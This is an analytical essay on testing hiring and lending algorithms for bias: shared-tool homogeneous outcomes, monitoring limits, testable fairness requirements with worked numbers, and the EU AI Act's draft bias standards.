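Suppose ten employers with similar jobs each select 40% of men and 36% of women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.90 and passes the four-fifths rule. If the employers decide independently, a woman who applies to all ten has about a 1% chance of ten rejections (0.64¹⁰). If all ten use the same tool with the same cutoff, she gets the same answer every time, so her chance of ten rejections is 64%.

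Now suppose the gap arises only because the tool rejects every woman who has taken a career break. These women are 10% of the female applicants. The tool selects 40% of the other women, so the overall rate for women is still 36% and the ratio is still 0.90. Yet a tenth of the women have no chance at any of the ten employers, whatever their skills. Pooling the employers' audit data would not reveal this, because an audit counts successful applications without tracking how often the same person is rejected.

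Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary software is worse than an arbitrary manager because many employers can use the same software. An applicant rejected under one employer's odd rule can apply elsewhere, but a rule that many employers share can shut her out of a whole field. The 1.1 billion rejections in the Workday case suggest how large the scale can be, although Workday's customers can set their own criteria.

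A shared tool can be better for applicants. If it judges people more accurately than ten separate managers would, fewer qualified people lose out overall. Its provider can also correct a mistake for every employer at once. Buying from different providers may not stop the same person from being rejected repeatedly, because the providers' models can share the same faults. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found some people whose data every available system misclassified.

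Usually only the provider has the data to detect that different employers are repeatedly rejecting the same person. It would have to link that person's applications across companies, which creates a privacy problem.

### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring means repeating the tests while the system is in use. It can reveal a problem only once the facts needed for the tests are known.

| What to check | When the facts are known | Records needed |
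|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | The same day | A saved set of applications and their old scores |
| Changes in who applies | At once | Each applicant's features and group |
| Selection rates | As decisions are made | Everyone's result at each stage, with the model version and cutoff |
| Staff overrides | As decisions are made | The recommendation, the final decision and the reason |
| Mistakes among people selected | Months or years later | Job performance, repayment or the result of an investigation |
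| Mistakes among people rejected | Only if someone checks | The results for a random sample of rejected or unflagged people |

Even when data is available immediately, a small organisation may have to wait until it has enough to detect a gap between groups. Suppose a model update lowers group B's selection rate from 50% to 40%, while group A's stays at 50%. An employer needs about 390 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 100 applicants a month from each group, that takes about four months. For a more selective employer with rates of 5% and 4%, the impact ratio is the same, but the same chance of detection requires about 6,700 applicants from each group, which takes more than five years.

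Checking more often does not solve this problem and adds false alarms. If an employer tests each month's results separately at the usual 5% threshold, a perfectly even-handed system has a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. The employer can set a stricter monthly threshold but will then take longer to notice real problems. Rerunning saved applications avoids the wait, since any change in their scores must come from the model.

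Missing records can limit monitoring. Barcelona Activa did not record which candidates the platform had filtered out, which search terms its staff had used or why they had chosen one person over another. It did not systematically find out whom employers hired, and 24% of its records lacked the candidate's sex. Galdón-Clavell could measure gaps in shortlisting but could not tell whether the platform had filtered out qualified women or the staff had passed them over.

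Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will require deployers to keep the system logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to compare selection rates, but most borrowers will still be repaying their loans when that period ends.

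## How would a requirement have to be written so that it can be tested?

A fairness requirement is testable if two competent people who apply it to the same system must reach the same verdict. "The system must not perpetuate historical bias" does not meet that standard, even though it sounds firm enough for a contract or a company policy.

Two testers could apply the sentence to the hiring tool from the first section and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. The first compares selection rates. The tool selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the same shares that past managers recorded as qualified, so she concludes that it has reproduced the old pattern and fails it. The second looks only at applicants recorded as qualified. The tool selects 80% of them in each group, so he concludes that it treats equally good applicants alike and passes it.

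The other words are no clearer. "Perpetuate" could mean "copy" or "make worse", "historical" could refer to this employer's past or to society's, and "the system" may or may not include the recruiter who reads the tool's shortlist. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The requirement does not specify whether fairness concerns approval rates, false positives or something else. "Financial background" might cover income, employment history or address. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop a lender from checking whether applicants can repay.

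### A testable version

Whoever writes a requirement has to decide nine things. The table shows these decisions for the hiring tool, assuming the jobs are in customer service.

| Item | Wording for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Whether an application reaches a recruiter, at the cutoff the employer really uses |
| Groups | A and B, as applicants describe themselves on a form that recruiters never see |
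| Label, and evidence that it is sound | "Qualified" means that a trained assessor judges the applicant able to do the job, using written criteria. Assessors do not see names, groups, the tool's scores or the managers' verdicts. Each year the employer checks their judgements against the later work of people it hired |
| Measure, and the reason for it | The true positive rate, because a qualified person's chance of reaching a recruiter should not depend on her group |
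| Tolerance and confidence level | Neither group's rate may be less than 0.85 times the other's. The tool passes if the whole 95% interval for the ratio is within this limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is unresolved |
| Data | 600 applications from each group, which an outside auditor draws at random from everyone who applied between January and June, counting each person once. The auditor also reports how many applicants gave no group and how many of them the tool selected |
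| Permitted justifications | The application arrived after the employer had filled the job. Resemblance to past hires is not a justification |
| Action required on failure | Within two weeks the employer stops automatic rejections, and recruiters read every application the tool rejected in the period, from both groups. A new version must pass before it rejects anyone. If the result is unresolved, assessors rate 300 more applications from each group, and a second unresolved result counts as a failure |
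| Retesting | Before first use, on past applications; after any change to the model, the cutoff or the job criteria; and every six months |

Naming the decision precisely matters most when several systems work in sequence. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that legally uses nationality and place of birth to score customers for money-laundering risk. A second model then uses that score in setting credit limits. If a rule only banned nationality as an input to the second model, the bank could easily comply while nationality still affected how much people could borrow.

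Labelling the files takes the most time. If an assessor spends ten minutes on each file, 1,200 files take 200 hours. Using the managers' records instead would take no assessor time, but those records may themselves be wrong.

Using the true positive rate as the measure keeps the list of justifications short. A requirement about selection rates would need an allowance for applicants who lack a licence that the job demands. The true positive rate is calculated only for qualified applicants, so it already excludes those without the licence.

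A tolerance of 0.85 means that if 80% of the qualified people from A reach a recruiter, at least 68% of those from B must too. A limit in percentage points would be too easy for a very selective employer to meet. The choice of 0.85 is a judgment, but the number of files limits how strict the tolerance can usefully be. If the managers' records are right and the tool passes qualified people from both groups at the same rate, it has about an 86% chance of meeting the requirement with 1,200 files. With a limit of 0.9, it would succeed only about one time in five, because the margin of error would take up nearly all of the tolerance. An employer that wants a stricter limit has to pay for more assessments.

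The two testers can now apply the requirement. If the managers' records were right, the assessors should find about 300 qualified people in the sample from A and 180 in the sample from B. The tool selected 240 of those from A and 144 of those from B, so the ratio is 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.10, and the tool passes. If the managers overlooked 200 qualified people from B, as in the earlier example, the assessors should find about 300 qualified people in that sample too, of whom the tool selected only about 154. The ratio is then 0.64, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.73, and the tool fails. In either case the testers will agree on the result, even if they disagree about whether this is the right requirement.

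### The same tool under other measures

Someone else could fill in the fourth row differently and defend the choice. The next table keeps the 0.85 limit and changes only the measure. Each cell gives the rate for A, then the rate for B.

| Measure | If the managers' records were right | If they overlooked 200 people from B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% and 80%: pass | 80% and 51%: fail |
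| Selection rate | 50% and 30%: fail | 50% and 30%: fail |
| Precision | 80% and 80%: pass | 80% and 86%: pass |

A supporter of equal selection rates could argue that even honest assessors read files shaped by earlier employers, who may have given people from B fewer chances to gain experience. A supporter of equal precision could argue that recruiters need a recommendation to mean the same thing for everyone.

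A provider would also be most comfortable with precision as the measure, because the tool passes in both columns, including the one where it misses almost half of the qualified people in group B. Under a requirement that set only a minimum for precision, B's 86% would even be the better result.

### Duties to reach a result, follow a process or disclose

The requirement in the table mainly obliges a company to achieve a result. A law can also require a company to follow a process, as the AI Act's rules on examining data do, or to publish information, as New York City's audit law does.

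Testing a result duty can prove how a tool treated a particular set of people by a particular measure, but not why, or how it will treat next year's applicants. The easiest way to game such a duty is to change who gets counted. An employer could lower the cutoff until the tool rejects hardly anyone, and leave the rejecting to a recruiter whom the requirement does not cover. The employer could also influence who applies. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The French equality regulator found this discriminatory, while Meta replied that its algorithms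 look for the people most likely to be interested. A garage whose advertisements reach few women could therefore treat every woman who applies fairly and still hire almost none.

Under a result duty, the burden of proof determines who bears the risk when test results are inconclusive. The small employer in the section on testing had only 40 applicants, too few to show whether the tool favoured either group. If the employer has to show that the tool is acceptable, it must give up a tool that may be harmless. If a regulator has to show that the tool is unacceptable, applicants must put up with one that may be badly biased. The requirement above puts this risk on the employer in the end, because the employer chose to use the tool and can collect more data, while an applicant can do neither. This would be hard on small firms, which might need to rely on a provider's combined test results, despite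 the weaknesses of pooled data.

Meeting a process duty proves only that a company took certain steps. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into lists of checks. Some are controls, which concern procedures and records, and the others are tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven checks on technical robustness are tests, but all seven on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system. An employer could pass all seven oversight checks with a recruiter who never overrides the system, and the experiments on human review suggest that such recruiters may be common.

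Companies can game a process duty by writing a thorough report on a question they expect to be harmless. Applicants then bear the risk, because a company that has followed the steps may keep using its tool without knowing how it affects them. But a process duty still works for an employer with 40 applicants, which is too few for any measurement to show much. It can also catch mistakes that a result duty would miss. The American health care algorithm did well when tested against recorded costs, but its developer might have noticed the problem if it had been required to explain its choice of label.

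Under a disclosure duty, a company has to show that it published some figures and, if anyone checks them, that they are accurate. New York's experience shows that employers can avoid or weaken the duty, for instance by deciding that their tool is not covered or by publishing results pooled with other companies'. Readers have to judge how reliable the figures are, and a rejected applicant, who has the most at stake, is unlikely to know how reliable an impact ratio of 0.9 from 60 people is. Disclosure does more good if it covers the terms of the test as well as the result. If the hiring tool's provider had published its reasons for choosing precision as the measure, a critic could have asked about the qualified people the tool rejected.

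A sensible requirement combines the three. The one for the hiring tool limits a result, but its rules about blind assessors are a process duty, and much of its effectiveness depends on them. It would be stronger if the employer also had to publish the completed table before the test.

### What software teams do now

Few organisations seem to write requirements in nearly this much detail. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, collected 686 passages from 65 non-academic sources, such as industry reports and blog posts. In 18 passages, the source defined fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, and only 8 used a statistical criterion such as equal true positive rates. Passages about reducing bias while training a model outnumbered those about requirements and policy by 55 to 14. The researchers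 conclude that attention to fairness is mostly reactive. Their counts show what companies and consultants write about, which may differ from what engineers do.

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a South American software company in 2024. The interviewees worked on four AI projects, including a sign language translator and a facial recognition system. Their bias testing was mostly improvised. Data scientists and programmers did most of it, with little involvement from professional testers. Some interviewees blamed pressure to deliver quickly, and one said that the team did not always have clear metrics, which made bias hard to identify.

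Several named accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate) as their means of finding bias. These measures can't be used to detect bias unless someone calculates them for each group. The hiring tool finds 640 of 800 qualified applicants, a recall of 80%. A tool that found 450 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A (90%) and 190 of the 300 in group B (63%) would have the same overall recall.

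The interviews come from one company, and none of the four projects was a hiring or lending system, so teams in those fields may be more careful. Still, the interviews suggest that a development team will not make a vague requirement precise. If the contract doesn't specify the measure, whoever runs the test will probably use the figures already on the screen.

Researchers have begun to propose templates for fairness requirements. Ramadan and colleagues want each one to name at least four things: the people it protects, the characteristics that should not affect them, the information that a system may use even if a group suffers as a result, and the notion of fairness to apply. A rule that blind people may not take a driving test is their example of such permitted information. They plan to build software to help engineers specify these items from a structured map of laws and concepts. The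 four items are a good start, but an engineer could specify them all for the hiring tool and still not know whether to trust the managers' records or how large a gap to allow.

### What the technical standards settle

In the EU, much of this detail is supposed to come from technical standards. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write them for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers.

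The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano. A related standard on quality management gives some idea of the timetable. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that national members voted down the quality management draft in a consultation that closed in January, after submitting 1,288 comments. The Commission cited the revised standard on 14 October, roughly a year after the consultation began. At the same pace, it would cite the bias standard around October 2027, two months before the AI Act's duties start to apply to hiring tools.

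The draft would settle several of the nine items, or at least require the provider to settle them. Napolitano reports that a provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It must then choose and justify a measure for each risk and set the tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, so uncertainty counts against the provider, as it does against the employer in the worked example.

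The draft names no measure for hiring or any other use, and it notes that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once. It requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore test the hiring tool at a lenient cutoff without testing what happens when an employer uses a strict one.

According to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft's scope includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer under their own specification of the system. An employer that specifies a tool to find people like its best current staff could argue that lower scores for women with career breaks are intended, and so outside the scope. The Charter's list of grounds should make that argument harder, and the word "includes" suggests that other bias may be covered too. Whatever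 the draft covers, the employer would still have to justify the effect under discrimination laws.

The word "unwanted" matters so much because standards writers define bias very broadly. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, quotes a late draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international specification, which defines bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. By that definition, preferring applicants with a licence is bias. The finished specification, which Europe adopted as CEN and CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers ways of treating bias in systems that sort cases into classes or predict numbers, so it would suit the hiring tool better than a chatbot that summarises CVs. It is a technical specification, not one of the standards that give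 companies the AI Act's presumption of compliance. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that it avoids directly addressing what counts as bias and how far a provider must reduce it.

Two American documents are also mainly about process. IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, has developers keep a bias profile too, recording whom a system could affect, how well the data represent them and what risks remain. NIST SP 1270, published in 2022 by the US government's standards institute, divides bias into systemic, human and statistical kinds and warns against addressing only the statistical kind. Both would help an employer ask better questions about the managers' records, but neither sets a numerical threshold for testing the hiring tool.

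### Who should choose the measure?

There are good reasons for leaving the measure open. A single measure written into the AI Act would apply to exam marking, benefit checks and job applications alike, and equal selection rates make more sense for some of these than for others. Davis and Schmidt point out that general laws last longer when specialists supply the technical detail and revise it as methods improve. But they also note that a standard covering every use may be too vague to guide anyone, while one with precise instructions may not fit the variety of systems or the differing values of the people affected.

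Napolitano objects that this leaves companies to decide what "fair" means. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare may assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not to the people the system evaluates, so an applicant has no right to learn in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it considers acceptable.

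Making providers fix their tolerances before testing gives limited protection, because a company that has spent months training a model already knows roughly how it performs on every common measure. The hiring tool's provider could truthfully record, before the official test, that it had chosen precision with a limit of 0.85, and be unlikely to fail. The duty to justify the choice helps only if someone with no stake in the outcome reads the justification.

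Moving the choice from companies to the standards bodies would not fully solve the problem, since their expertise is mainly technical and the question is partly political. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that other critics have raised. The bodies arguably lack the authority to answer the question themselves, but groups with opposed interests may never agree on an answer. Outsiders also have trouble following the work, because drafts are confidential until the public consultation. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

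Faster approval makes this worse. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote on delayed AI standards if the public consultation ends in approval, and to address the comments in the next version. If the bias standard is approved this way, objections raised now to the freedom it gives providers may not lead to changes until after companies have begun to rely on it.

The choice of fairness measure can depend on context without being left to each company. For CV screening, a regulator could set a default measure, such as equal true positive rates against independently checked labels. A provider that preferred another measure could use it after publishing its reasons and the tool's results on both measures. People who think selection rates matter more could then put their case to the regulator before the tool rejects anyone.
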